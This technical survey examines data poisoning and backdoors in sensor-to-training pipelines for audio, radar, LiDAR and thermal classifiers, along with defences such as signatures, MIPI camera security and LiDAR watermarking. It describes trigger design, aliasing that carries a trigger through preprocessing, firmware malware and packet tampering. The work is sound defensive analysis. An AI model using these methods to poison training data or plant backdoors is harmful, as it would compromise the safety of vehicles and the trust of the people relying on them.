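# Data Poisoning Through Unauthenticated Stages of Sensor-to-Training Pipelines

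## The path from a sensor to a trained model

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "car" and "truck". A training program gives it thousands of labeled examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The classifier learns what a truck sounds like only from these examples, so a person who can change them can change what it learns.

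The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017, the paper BadNets showed that a small patch on some of the training images could plant a hidden behaviour in an image classifier. Most research on such hidden behaviours since then has also focused on images.

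Models that classify sound, radio signals, radar returns, LiDAR scans or thermal images get their training data through more stages than most models do. The data passes through devices, networks, scripts and people, and each stage often accepts whatever the previous one delivered. A stage is unauthenticated if the next one accepts its output without proof of who produced it and that it is unchanged.

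### One truck, from microphone to model

A recording of a truck passing a roadside microphone can become an example in a training set. Two published projects together document nearly every step in this process. *The Life of a New York City Noise Sensor Network* (Mydlarz, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes 55 microphones on window ledges and light poles and the servers that support them. For *IDMT-Traffic*, Abeßer, Gourishetti and colleagues (2021) recorded 4,718 passing vehicles in and around Ilmenau, Germany, and trained classifiers to distinguish cars, trucks and motorcycles.

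The first stage is capture, in which the microphone turns the air pressure changes made by the truck's engine and tyres into a voltage. In the New York devices, a chip inside the microphone's housing then converts the voltage to digits. Anyone can add to the data at this stage without a password, because the microphone records any nearby sound, whether it comes from a truck or a loudspeaker. Spoofing is sending a sensor false physical signals so that it records something that is not there.

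The device's own software then processes the signal. In New York, a small controller corrects for the microphone's uneven response to different pitches and sends 48,000 samples a second to a single-board computer. That computer keeps 10-second clips at random intervals, about three a minute, then compresses and encrypts them. Anyone who can change this software can alter a clip before anyone else has seen it. The project's engineers legitimately have this access, because they log in to the devices remotely and update their code in batches from a shared repository.

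The device sends the clip over Wi-Fi or a cable to one of two receiving servers, which caches it and moves it to a storage drive, into folders sorted by data type, sensor and date. The device, the receiving server and the storage administrators can all write to the clip, as can anyone with their credentials. Each clip is encrypted with its own random password, which the device then encrypts with a public key. Only a single decryption server holds the matching private key, which keeps the voices of passers-by private. But anyone with the public key can encrypt a file, so correct encryption does not prove that a clip came from the microphone.

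Preprocessing converts the sound into the model's input. Abeßer and colleagues averaged the left and right channels, reduced the sampling rate to 22,050 samples per second, and computed mel-spectrograms, which are grids showing how much energy the sound has in each pitch band at each moment. They then cut out two-second patches. With 16 pitch bands, the coarsest setting they tried, a two-second patch of the truck recording shrinks from 44,100 samples to a grid of roughly 1,400 numbers. The script's author can change the data at this stage, and so can the maintainers of every software library the script calls. The team also rescaled each pitch band using its average and spread across all the patches in a set, so altering one recording slightly shifts the numbers for every other vehicle in that set.

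The label usually comes from a different source than the recording. In Ilmenau, a video camera ran beside the microphones only to show which vehicle had passed and in which direction, and it was aimed low to avoid faces and licence plates. Only an annotation links a sound file to a truck. The annotation's time matters as much as its class, because the researchers centred each vehicle's patch on the annotated moment of passing. An annotation that is ten seconds off would produce a two-second patch of empty road labelled "truck".

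Other projects have strangers label their data. *SONYC-UST-V2* (Cartwright, Cramer and colleagues, 2020) presents 18,510 clips from the New York network, each labelled by ear by three online volunteers. The volunteers' agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so a dishonest label could easily pass as an honest mistake. For the project's baseline model, a sound counted as present if at least one volunteer had marked it. A single volunteer could therefore add a sound that was not there, but could not remove one that another volunteer had marked. Staff checked the labels of 1,380 clips, but the baseline's training labels came entirely from the volunteers.

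Next, a person or a script writes the manifest, the file that lists a dataset's samples with their labels and locations. The truck's row contains a file name, the label "truck", and perhaps a place and time. Anyone with permission to save the file can change that label in a text editor.

Another list, or another column, divides the samples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which its developers evaluate it. Abeßer and colleagues trained on two locations with speed limits of 30 and 50 km/h and tested on one with a limit of 70 km/h. Cartwright and colleagues used different sensors for training and validation (the checks made during training) and took the test clips from a later period. Whoever controls the split decides whether the truck sample is used for training or testing. That choice can change the test result, since a false label in the test set makes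 a wrong answer count as a right one.

Finally, the training program reads the manifest, loads each patch and adjusts the model's weights. In the Ilmenau experiments, training took up to 250 passes through the data. The people who write this program have the last chance to alter the data, as it loads. They could also alter the finished weights directly, which NIST classifies separately as model poisoning because the dataset may be clean.

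In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a study of a vehicle-sound classifier, Dahme (2025) assumes an attacker who can write to any one of these unsigned files or scripts. This attacker could be a compromised labelling firm, an insider or someone in the supply chain, and needs access to only one stage of the path.

### Kinds of poisoning

The simplest way for an attacker to poison the truck sample is a label flip, which changes only the sample's label and leaves the recording untouched. The attacker might change "truck" to "car" in the manifest, for example. With enough flips, the model learns to classify similar sounds as cars.

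A backdoor is a subtler behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Suppose the attacker adds a short tone, the trigger, to the truck recording and relabels it "car". The trained model then recognises ordinary trucks but reports "car" whenever a truck passes while the tone is sounding.

Both of these leave a false label that a careful listener could catch. A clean-label attack changes only the recordings, so every label remains correct. The attacker adds the tone to the truck recording and leaves it under "truck", hoping that the model will learn to treat the tone as a sign of trucks and later report a truck when a car passes with the tone playing. NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. That describes the New York arrangement well, because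 a person who could tamper with a clip on the device would not need to touch the labels, which honest volunteers would supply afterwards. Clean-label attacks require less access, but according to NIST they typically need more poisoned samples to work.

Researchers score all of these by attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs that the poisoned model gets wrong in the way the attacker intended. If the attacker wants trucks to pass as cars, and the model classifies 90 of 100 test trucks as cars, the rate is 90%. This rate means little without the same measurement on a clean model. One classifier that Abeßer and colleagues trained without any attack classified 60% of the trucks in its test set as cars and only 39% correctly, which they attributed to the small difference in size between the two kinds of vehicle. An attack success rate of 60% against that classifier would therefore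 not show that the poisoning had any effect.

The poisoning rate, the share of the dataset that an attacker alters, needs similar care because it depends on the denominator. The Ilmenau training set held 5,286 patches, of which 290 were trucks. An attacker who relabelled 29 of the trucks would have changed a tenth of them but only about 0.5% of all patches. Both figures are correct but give very different impressions of how much access the attacker needed.

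### Poisoning and attacks on a model already in use

All of this happens before or during training. Other attacks target the inputs to a trained model and leave the model itself unchanged. NIST calls the main one evasion, in which the attacker modifies an input so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a truck driver could play a carefully designed noise while passing the microphone so that the model classifies the truck as a car. The model's weights stay the same, so without the noise it would give the same answer for that truck as it would have before the attack.

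In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to place a trigger in the training data and then present it again to the running model. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the model's inputs.

Spoofing a sensor can be either an attack on a model in use or data poisoning, and the two are easily confused. Playing a false sound through a loudspeaker beside a microphone is an attack on a model in use if the classifier is processing live audio, but it is poisoning if the recording goes into a training set. The physical act is the same, but evidence that one attack works does not establish that the other would. An experiment in which a false signal fools a running model shows that the sensor will record the signal and that this model will misclassify it. It does not show whether the recording would survive filtering and labelling,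 or whether a model trained on it among thousands of genuine recordings would learn anything from it.

Sensor data collected during operation becomes training data when operators retrain a deployed model on it. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to treat them as normal, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed.

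### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Engineers have used hashes for decades to detect altered files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits whether the file is a two-second patch or a year of traffic, and changing one sample in the truck recording gives a completely different result. Merkle trees extend this check to many files at once by combining the hashes of a whole dataset into one. But because computing a hash requires no secret, an intruder who can replace both the recording and its stored hash can make the two match.

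A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key that sender and receiver share. The microphone's computer would calculate a short tag from the recording and the key, and the server would repeat the calculation with the same key and compare the tags. NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* defines it as a checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes. An intruder without the key cannot make a valid tag for an altered recording. But the server also has the key, so an outsider cannot tell whether the server or the microphone's computer made the tag.

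A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and uses it to sign, and anyone may have the other to check the signature. A valid signature therefore ties the file to the holder of the secret key, who cannot easily disown it later, a property that IEEE's overview *Message authentication* calls non-repudiation. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends that data owners sign original datasets and that whoever later revises the data signs the revision. Signed revisions matter because honest processing constantly changes files. For example, the truck's spectrogram has a different hash from its sound file. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, connects the two.

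A matching hash shows that the truck's record has not changed since the hash was computed, provided the hash itself is trustworthy. A valid signature shows who produced or approved the record, as long as nobody has stolen the key. No calculation on the file can show whether the record is true.

Suppose the annotator in Ilmenau, tired or bribed, watches the video, sees a truck, types "car" and signs the record. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so every later stage can confirm beyond reasonable doubt that this person approved this exact record and that nobody has changed it since. The label is still false, and now nobody without a key can correct it without invalidating the signature. Similarly, if a loudspeaker plays truck noise in front of a microphone that signs its own recordings, the microphone will produce an authentic, unaltered recording of a truck that was never there.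 The NSA acknowledges this limit for content credentials, a signed form of provenance for media files. They help establish where content came from, but do not by themselves show whether it is true.

Signatures are still useful because they identify who signed a false label. If the label is discovered, the project can pull every other record that the same person signed. But discovering it requires evidence from outside the file, such as a second annotator's label or the video.

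### What the sensors measure

Roadside sound is one of five cases, and the path is much the same in the other four. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides radio sensing into collection, preprocessing, feature extraction and prediction, and the same stages could describe the truck example. The cases differ in the physical quantity measured and the form in which it reaches the model.

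Acoustic sensing measures changes in air pressure. The model usually receives a spectrogram, as above, though some models take the raw samples.

Radio-frequency sensing measures radio waves at an antenna, either to identify the transmitter or to infer what was in the waves' path, such as a person moving through a room with Wi-Fi. The model receives a series of measurements of signal strength, frequency shift, phase, or channel state information, which records how the surroundings altered a known signal.

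Radar also uses radio waves, but it transmits its own and analyses the echo. In the common automotive type, the transmitted frequency rises at a constant rate S. An echo from an object at distance d returns after 2d/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitted frequency has risen by 2dS/c, and the software calculates the distance from this difference. It uses repeated sweeps to measure the object's speed and several antennas to measure its direction. The model receives a grid of these values or a point cloud.

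LiDAR similarly uses laser light to measure the distance to each surface it strikes, by timing pulses or comparing their phase. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the output as a three-dimensional point cloud, which is a list of positions, each with the intensity of the returning light.

Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, and the model receives an image in which brightness roughly represents temperature. Other infrared cameras, such as the 0.9 to 1.7 micron vehicle sensors that Gupta and Passerone mention, detect mostly reflected light, as ordinary cameras do. People, engines and road surfaces emit mainly at longer wavelengths, around 8 to 14 microns.

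## The scene, the sensor and the data link

An attacker can alter a recording before it is saved as a file by changing the scene the sensor observes, the software inside the sensor, or the data on the link from the sensor to a computer. None of these attacks requires access to the dataset.

### Staged scenes

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) poisoned a traffic-light classifier without touching its training files or labels. The classifier used camera images from a driving simulator. It scored 99.57% in the town where it was trained but only 65.51% in a second town, so its operator would have good reason to collect new images there and retrain.

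The attacker in this scenario rents electronic billboards next to some of the second town's traffic lights. While the car collects images, each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. A human labels the colour of every light correctly. Near those lights, the animal predicts the label as well as the lamp does, so nothing in the training data favours the lamp. Once cars with the trained classifier are on the road, the attacker swaps the animals, showing a cat with green, a fish with red and a dog with yellow. In this report's terms, this is a clean-label attack, and the mismatched billboard is the trigger.

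The billboards did no harm by themselves, since a classifier retrained on clean images still scored 98.25% on test images that contained them. Accuracy under attack fell to 77% when the attacker had billboards at 3 of the 37 lights during training, to 64% with 9, and to 33.89% with all 37. Although 33.89% is close to chance for three colours, the classifier evidently still relied partly on the lamps. Every billboard in the test pointed to a wrong colour, so a model that used only the animals would have scored close to zero. The false association also carried over to other places. Poisoning three lights still lowered accuracy to 85% when the test billboards stood at different lights from the training billboards.

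The three lights are a small part of the town and of the dataset. The dataset held 12,400 images of each colour, captured at 60 a second. If the car recorded every light about equally often, the three lights supplied roughly 3,000 images, which is 8% of the total and less than a minute of driving data.

The principle also applies to sensors other than cameras. Any model may learn from a signal that reliably accompanies the right answer, and an attacker can create such a signal with sound, heat or reflective objects (experiments with LiDAR trigger objects are described later). But the numbers come from a simulator, and the attacker needed billboards that changed in step with the lights.

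### False signals

Spoofing needs no real object in the scene. To spoof a LiDAR, the attacker fires laser pulses timed to look like reflections. To spoof a radar, the attacker transmits a signal that imitates the radar's own waveform, which creates false echoes. An attacker can also target a microphone with ultrasound that people nearby can't hear, and imperfections in the microphone's electronics turn part of it into audible sound in the recording.

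Nearly all research on spoofing concerns systems in operation. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, selected 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and on countermeasures. They sorted the attacks into 34 kinds and traced each one from a false reading to braking, a collision or some other physical result. None of the 34 paths goes through a training set, partly because they were studying vehicles in motion. Still, no published experiment appears to have aimed a laser, ultrasonic or radar spoofer at a sensor and then trained a model on what the sensor recorded.

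The closest example is a radio simulation in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019), in which a transmitter shares a channel with other traffic. The transmitter listens briefly at the start of each time slot, and a neural network uses its ten latest readings to predict whether the channel is idle. The attacker transmits a short burst during the listening period of slots that would otherwise be free.

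This experiment is valuable because it tested the same burst against both the running network and its retraining data. Against the running network, the burst made idle slots look busy, so the transmitter stayed silent. Its throughput, measured as successful transmissions divided by idle slots, fell from 98.96% to 3.13%. When the attacker sent bursts only while the transmitter was collecting data for retraining, throughput fell to 87.27%.

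So the burst reduced performance by about 96 percentage points as an attack on a running model and by about 12 as poisoning. The poisoned network also failed differently. Because the labels still came from the true state of the channel, the bursts produced training examples that paired a strong signal with the label "idle". The retrained network mistook 69 busy slots for idle ones, compared with 2 before the attack, and the share of transmissions that succeeded fell from 96.94% to 60.76%. The 87.27% figure slightly overstates performance because it includes 8 transmissions that happened to succeed in busy slots. The transmitter successfully used only 88 of 110 idle slots, or 80%.

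These are small numbers from one simulated arrangement of 500 test slots, but they are a good reason not to treat a spoofing result as a poisoning result. Poisoning did much less damage than spoofing here, but the damage remained after the attack stopped.

### What a physical attacker would still need

A roadside attacker has to be present while the sensor is collecting training data, so targeting a survey car requires knowing its route and schedule. Zhang and colleagues explain that a LiDAR spoofer also needs a suitable angle and distance, can add only a limited number of points, and gets worse results in fog, heavy rain or snow. Some newer LiDARs check the timing of returns or encode their pulses so that an outsider cannot easily imitate them. Fixed sensors are easier targets. The New York microphones, for example, never move and keep about half of the audio they pick up.

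The attacker also needs enough time at the scene. Gupta and Passerone write a poisoned dataset as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the original data and Δ is the set of injected, altered or mislabelled samples, whose size is limited by |Δ| ≤ ε. For an attacker with access to a server, ε depends mostly on how much tampering would escape a data check, but for one with a laser beside a road, it depends on how many seconds the car spends within range. A single pass might add a few hundred frames to a dataset of many thousands.

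Labels may be the hardest part, because the attacker usually has no control over them. In Ilmenau, the annotations came from video, so playing truck noise from a loudspeaker on an empty road would not have added a truck to the dataset. If the noise had played while a car went by, the recording would have been labeled as a car but sounded like a truck, which might help an attacker who wanted the two confused.

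A similar problem arises with a phantom object in a LiDAR scan. An annotator who checks the camera image will see nothing there and draw no box, so the model learns to treat such a cluster of points as background. That helps an attacker who wants the model to ignore real objects, but not one who wants it to see phantoms. If the operator lets an existing detector propose the labels, the phantom must first fool that detector, which can be hard. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) added spoofed points to real scans from Sunnyvale, California, and ran them through Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They varied the angle and shape of the points, but never produced an obstacle without tailoring the points to the detector. In other experiments, more carefully designed points have produced ghost vehicles.

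### Malicious code inside the sensor

A modern LiDAR contains a small computer whose firmware, or built-in software, turns detected echoes into distances, filters them and packs them for transmission. An attacker who can run code on this computer can add, remove or move points, or stop the output altogether, without standing beside the road.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) tested this on a commercial LiDAR. Engineers at its manufacturer, Ouster, helped the researchers put dormant malware into a special version of the firmware in a closed test environment, so the study is not evidence of a weakness in the products Ouster sells. The researchers could activate the malware remotely to make the sensor report people who were not there, hide real objects or go into a fault state. On a self-driving vehicle with unmodified production software, these effects led to an aborted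 mission, a collision with a traffic barrel and an emergency stop. The researchers demonstrated each outcome once. The vehicle's cameras worked normally throughout but did not prevent any of these outcomes.

Those results come from a running system, and the study did not train a driving model on the false data. They still suggest that such data would be hard to find in a recording later. The false people had a point density within 5% of that of real pedestrians in the same scene, and because the malware generates every false point, its designer can adjust such properties to match the surroundings. The packets also kept their normal format and timing.

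Compromised firmware would avoid two of the roadside attacker's difficulties, because it is present whenever the sensor is recording and one version can reach every unit in a production run. It might also cause labeling errors. If the code removed a certain kind of object and annotators worked only from the point cloud, they would unknowingly label that space as empty. If they worked from camera images, they would draw a box with few or no points in it, which a reviewer might notice.

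A digital signature on the sensor's output does not help, because the malware acts before the device signs the data. Whichever key it uses, the device signs whatever the firmware outputs, including false points.

A manufacturer can control what code a sensor runs by signing the firmware and having the device refuse to start any version without a valid signature, a process called secure boot. Hallyburton and Pajic describe several gaps in this protection. A vehicle's main computer usually has secure boot, but a sensor may not. An attacker inside a firmware supplier can insert code before the firmware is signed, so the malicious version carries a genuine signature. Signing also typically doesn't cover calibration tables and settings, which affect the sensor's output.

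They recommend that sensors also prove to the receiving computer which code they are running, a technique called runtime attestation that is not yet standard for sensors. It would expose a device whose firmware someone had replaced after delivery, but not malicious code in the approved version, because the check accepts that version. Addressing that risk means auditing the firmware and vetting whoever wrote it.

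### LiDAR data on the network

Even a sensor that measures correctly has to transmit its data, and Gupta and Passerone list interception during data collection as a way to poison a vision system. Many LiDARs use UDP, an internet protocol that sends independent packets called datagrams. UDP includes a checksum to detect accidental damage but has no way to verify who sent a packet.

*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines what an attacker with access only to these datagrams could do. The Velodyne HDL-32E, a LiDAR with 32 lasers, needs about 175 datagrams for one full sweep. Each contains a timestamp and a table of distances and intensities in a fixed order. The direction of each measurement follows from its position in the table and the sensor's rotation. An attacker can therefore change how far away a point appears but can barely change its direction.

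The fixed format lets the receiver check each sweep, and the paper sets out four tests that a sweep must pass. The number of points in a sweep must not exceed a maximum α, because each direction yields one point, or two if the sensor is set to report two echoes per pulse. The number must also reach a minimum β, because most pulses hit something. The datagrams must arrive on schedule. If y is the difference between the expected and the measured interval, and σ is the usual spread of that difference, then (y/σ)² must stay below a threshold γ. When the sensor reports two echoes for one pulse, the second must not be closer than the first.

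Suppose a LiDAR faces a wall 40 metres away, and an attacker changes a few hundred of the distances so that they trace the outline of a person at 12 metres. The altered sweep passes every test because it has as many points as before, its datagrams arrive at the same times, and the sensor reports only one echo per pulse, so there is no echo order to check. A sweep in which the attacker replaces a real pedestrian's distances with those of the wall behind also passes. The tests can detect missing, surplus or badly timed data, but they cannot check whether the distances match what was on the road.

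Hallyburton and colleagues tried five attacks on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. They added a false object, removed a real one, shifted a real one towards or away from the vehicle, and replayed earlier LiDAR data either forwards or in reverse. They also ran two of the attacks against Apollo in a simulator, where the false object made the car brake hard and the reversed replay made it hit a stopped car.

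They then tested two defences that compare the LiDAR with a camera. One is a monitor that keeps a separate confidence score for each object from each sensor and rejects the object if the scores differ too much. The other estimates each object's position in three dimensions from the camera alone, tracks objects separately for each sensor, and combines the tracks only at the end. The three-dimensional estimate matters because an ordinary camera detection gives an object's direction but not its distance, so an object that has moved along the line of sight still seems to match the image.

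The table gives the share of scenes in which each attack made the vehicle perceive a danger that did not exist. The first figure is for KITTI and the second for nuScenes.

| Attack | LiDAR only | LiDAR and camera | With disagreement monitor | With separate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Replay | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
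| Reversed replay | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Shifted object | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |
| Removed object | 5% / 5% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 4% | 0% / 3% |

Separate tracking is clearly the better defence, although these figures are less favourable than those in the paper's introduction, which gives under 5% for separate tracking across all attacks and under 20% for the monitor against false objects. The bottom row can mislead because the measure counts only imaginary dangers, so a vehicle that has stopped detecting a real car registers as safe. Even with separate tracking, the shifted-object attack made the system miss about 0.4 more objects per frame on both datasets. When the sensors disagree, the system treats the object as false and discards it, which is wrong if the attacker has deleted a real object from one sensor's data.

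All of this concerns vehicles making decisions in real time. The owner of a training set could make the same comparison offline, with more computing power and more time, but the study did not measure this.

### The MIPI framework

Authenticating the data is more direct than looking for contradictions in it. The MIPI Alliance is an industry body that writes standards for connecting components, and its CSI-2 interface is a common way to send images from a sensor to a processor. MIPI Alliance (2024) released the MIPI Camera Security Framework on 29 October 2024 to protect that connection in vehicles.

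MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes how the framework divides the work among several specifications. Camera Security v1.0 lets the processor authenticate the sensor and set up a secure session with it. A companion document, Camera Security Profiles v1.0, standardises the options so that products from different companies can work together. Camera Service Extensions (CSE) v2.0 then protects the images by adding message authentication codes to the data stream. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists a version that provides only these codes, for sensors with limited hardware, and a faster version that can also encrypt the images.

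Commands travel in the other direction, from the processor to the sensor, and an attacker who can change a sensor's settings can change its recordings without touching the image data. The specification for this channel took longer to finish. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024), in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, expected it by the end of 2024. According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, it came out in December 2025 and adds authentication codes and optional encryption to the commands.

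Despite its name, the framework also covers sensors other than cameras. MIPI Alliance counts LiDARs and radars as image sensors, and Embedded Computing Design's *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* adds infrared sensors to the devices that use CSI-2. A LiDAR or radar can use the framework if it sends its data over CSI-2, but one that sends UDP datagrams over Ethernet, like the Velodyne, needs other protection.

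Support for the standard also does not guarantee that every image is authenticated. Manufacturers can protect whole frames, selected parts of them or nothing, and they can change the level of protection from one frame to the next. These options exist because computing the codes takes power and produces heat inside a small sensor. A buyer training on the recordings would need to know which level was in use.

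Regulation gives manufacturers some reason to act. Hawkes and Wietfeldt point to UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to road vehicles sold in 64 countries since July 2024. Its examples of threats include manipulated sensor data and the replacement of a genuine sensor with an unauthorised one. The regulation requires adequate controls, and MIPI's framework is one possible way to provide them.

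Evidence of adoption is still thin and comes mostly from suppliers. Traiger (2025), in *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard*, reported on OMNIVISION's OX08D20 car camera sensor, which is scheduled for mass production in the last quarter of 2026. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* advertises a ready-made CSE design for chipmakers. Both concern camera data, and neither shows that a LiDAR or radar has the protection or that a vehicle on the road uses it. Outside researchers cannot easily examine the design because only MIPI members have access to the security specifications.

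### A watermark made of moved points

*Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection* (Marazzi, Longari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which the LiDAR hides a secret message in the positions of its own points, and the receiving computer checks that the message is intact. The method needs no special interface or extra data.

The method divides the space around the vehicle into slices 10 centimetres thick, once along each of the three axes. Each slice that contains points carries one bit, which is 1 if the average position of its points is in the upper half of the slice and 0 otherwise. When a slice has the wrong bit, the LiDAR shifts some of its points by half the slice's thickness, or 5 centimetres. The sequence of bits comes from a secret key and the current time, so it changes with every sweep, and a replayed recording will have the wrong sequence.

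Every point belongs to three slices, one for each axis, so moving it can disturb three bits. Empty slices carry no bit, and the sequence continues at the next occupied slice. This makes it difficult to delete an object without disturbing the sequence, because emptying a slice puts every later bit out of place.

The team tested the method on KITTI scans. In a test that copied objects from 14 scans to a thousand positions each, it detected 98.6% of the inserted objects. It also detected 64 of 68 removed objects (94.1%). It raised no false alarms during the evaluation. On a laptop processor, embedding the message took 39 milliseconds on average and checking it took 32, while the LiDAR completes a sweep every 100 milliseconds.

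The method deliberately makes the measurements slightly less accurate. In 16 scans, the boxes that a standard detector drew around objects moved by up to 8.7 centimetres along one axis, changed in length by up to 11.5 centimetres and turned by up to 3 degrees. Using thicker slices far from the vehicle increased these maximum errors to 17 centimetres, 26 centimetres and 4 degrees. Marazzi and colleagues consider the differences slight enough for driving, which seems reasonable for finding a car in the next lane. They did not train a model on watermarked scans, so the effect of thousands of them on what a model learns is unknown. The watermark also does not protect against malicious firmware, because the LiDAR itself embeds the message.

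### Where the protection ends

MIPI Alliance describes its protection as "silicon to silicon", meaning from the sensor chip to the processor that receives the data. This covers the whole path in a driving system, but to build a training set, the processor or a data recorder must also write the images to storage, and someone must copy them to a server. The framework's published description does not mention authenticating those stored files.

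Saving the authentication codes with the recording would be of limited help. The processor shares the secret key with the sensor, so anyone who controls the processor could alter a frame and compute a valid code for it. To check the codes, a research group that receives the recording a year later would also need a key from a session that ended long ago. Hallyburton and colleagues note that LiDAR datasets store point clouds as matrices, not as the original datagrams. A code computed over a datagram cannot verify a matrix unless someone has also kept the datagram.

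The watermark is in the points themselves, so it would remain in a stored scan, and someone with the key and the original timestamps could in principle check it later. But common steps before training, such as rotating a scan into the vehicle's coordinates or discarding every second point, would scramble the message just as tampering does, so a failed check would not show whether the scan had been attacked.

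## Preprocessing code, labels and dataset releases

Once a recording is in storage, an attacker needs only write access to a file or a script, and no longer has to be near the sensor or its data link. Dahme lists six places in an audio training pipeline where such access would help, and rates how exposed each is to a label flip and to a backdoor.

| Stage | Label flip | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sound files | Low | High |
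| Annotation files | High | Low |
| Feature manifest | High | High |
| Spectrogram code | Low | High |
| Training, validation and test splits | High | Medium |
| Model checkpoint | Not applicable | High |

Dahme gives no reasons for these ratings. They are one author's judgement, because the paper's experiments changed only labels and spectrograms and did not compare stages. But most of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

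A sound file usually contains no label, so someone who can edit only sound files can add a trigger but cannot flip a label. Some datasets keep the label in the file or folder name, so renaming is enough to flip it. Annotation files contain labels but no sound. The feature manifest links each label to a spectrogram, so someone who edits it can change the label or link it to a different spectrogram. Spectrogram code processes every recording and normally doesn't use the labels. The checkpoint file contains trained weights and no labels, but an attacker can replace the weights with those of a backdoored model.

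The ratings for splits are harder to justify. "High" for label flips makes sense only if the split files also contain the labels. If they list only file names, an attacker could keep trucks out of the training set but not relabel them. An attacker who controls the split can decide whether poisoned samples reach training but cannot create any, which may explain the "Medium" rating for backdoors.

The "Low" rating for backdoors through annotation files may be too low. Someone who can edit only labels could, in principle, make a car horn the trigger by relabeling every truck recording that happens to contain one.

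### What preprocessing does to a trigger

Preprocessing discards most of a recording, and in the process a trigger may disappear, survive, or appear for the first time.

Dahme resampled the clips to 16,000 samples a second, a rate that can represent only frequencies below 8,000 hertz. A recording made at 48,000 samples a second could contain a tone at 20,000 hertz, which is too high for most adults to hear. Good resampling software removes the tone by filtering out everything above 8,000 hertz first. A script that simply keeps every third sample shifts the tone to |20,000 − 16,000| = 4,000 hertz, which is easy to hear, and the model would then train on it.

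The spectrogram code can also add a trigger that the sound file does not contain. Dahme's backdoor was a bright square of 12 by 12 cells, about an eighth of a second wide, stamped directly onto the spectrograms. Someone auditing that dataset by listening to the clips would hear nothing wrong with them.

A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, is reversible and loses nothing by itself, but the steps around it lose information. Many programs keep only the strength of each frequency and drop its phase, which would largely erase a trigger made of phase shifts. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a radar system for recognising hand gestures that applies three transforms, for distance, speed and angle, and then removes clutter. If the clutter filter removes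 stationary objects, it would erase a metal plate on the wall but keep one attached to a moving hand.

Many LiDAR models divide space into small boxes, called voxels, and summarise the points in each. If the summary is an average, moving single points by a few centimetres changes little, but adding a cluster to an empty box has a clear effect. Experiments suggest that a cluster can survive this step. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) designed a 250-point trigger using a detector that works on individual points, because sorting points into voxels interrupts the gradient calculations they needed. The trigger still worked when they poisoned the training data of a detector that uses voxels and another that uses vertical columns.

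Thermal cameras commonly record 14-bit values, with 16,384 levels, while an ordinary greyscale image has 256. If a program divides the full range evenly, 64 raw levels share each shade of grey. A pattern 20 levels warmer than its surroundings would then shift some pixels by one shade and leave the others unchanged. But many programs stretch each image between its coldest and hottest pixels. In a scene that spans only 512 levels, each shade covers two, so the same pattern would be ten shades brighter. With stretching, one very hot object, such as an exhaust pipe, can also change the brightness of everything else in the picture. Experiments would be needed to show whether a model would learn from differences this small.

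### Image-scaling attacks

Researchers have tested poisoning through image scaling by training models, not only by calculation. Most image classifiers accept only one size of input, so a program shrinks each picture first. When reducing an image from 256 to 32 pixels on each side, the simplest method keeps one pixel from every block of 64 and ignores the rest. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels can control the small image the model receives, while the full-size picture is barely changed and still looks ordinary to a person who opens the file.

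*Adversarial RAW* (2022) applies the image-scaling attack to a camera's imaging pipeline. It expresses scaling as O = L·A·R, where A is the large image, O is the small one, and L and R are matrices that depend on the scaling method. Because scaling is linear and gives most pixels in A little or no weight, the attacker can calculate the smallest change to A that produces a chosen O.

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) were the first to combine such attacks with data poisoning. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and enlarged the images to 256 pixels a side so that they could then be scaled down. Their trigger was a black square in the lower left corner, and they labeled the poisoned images with the class they wanted the model to predict. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked almost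 every time. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate.

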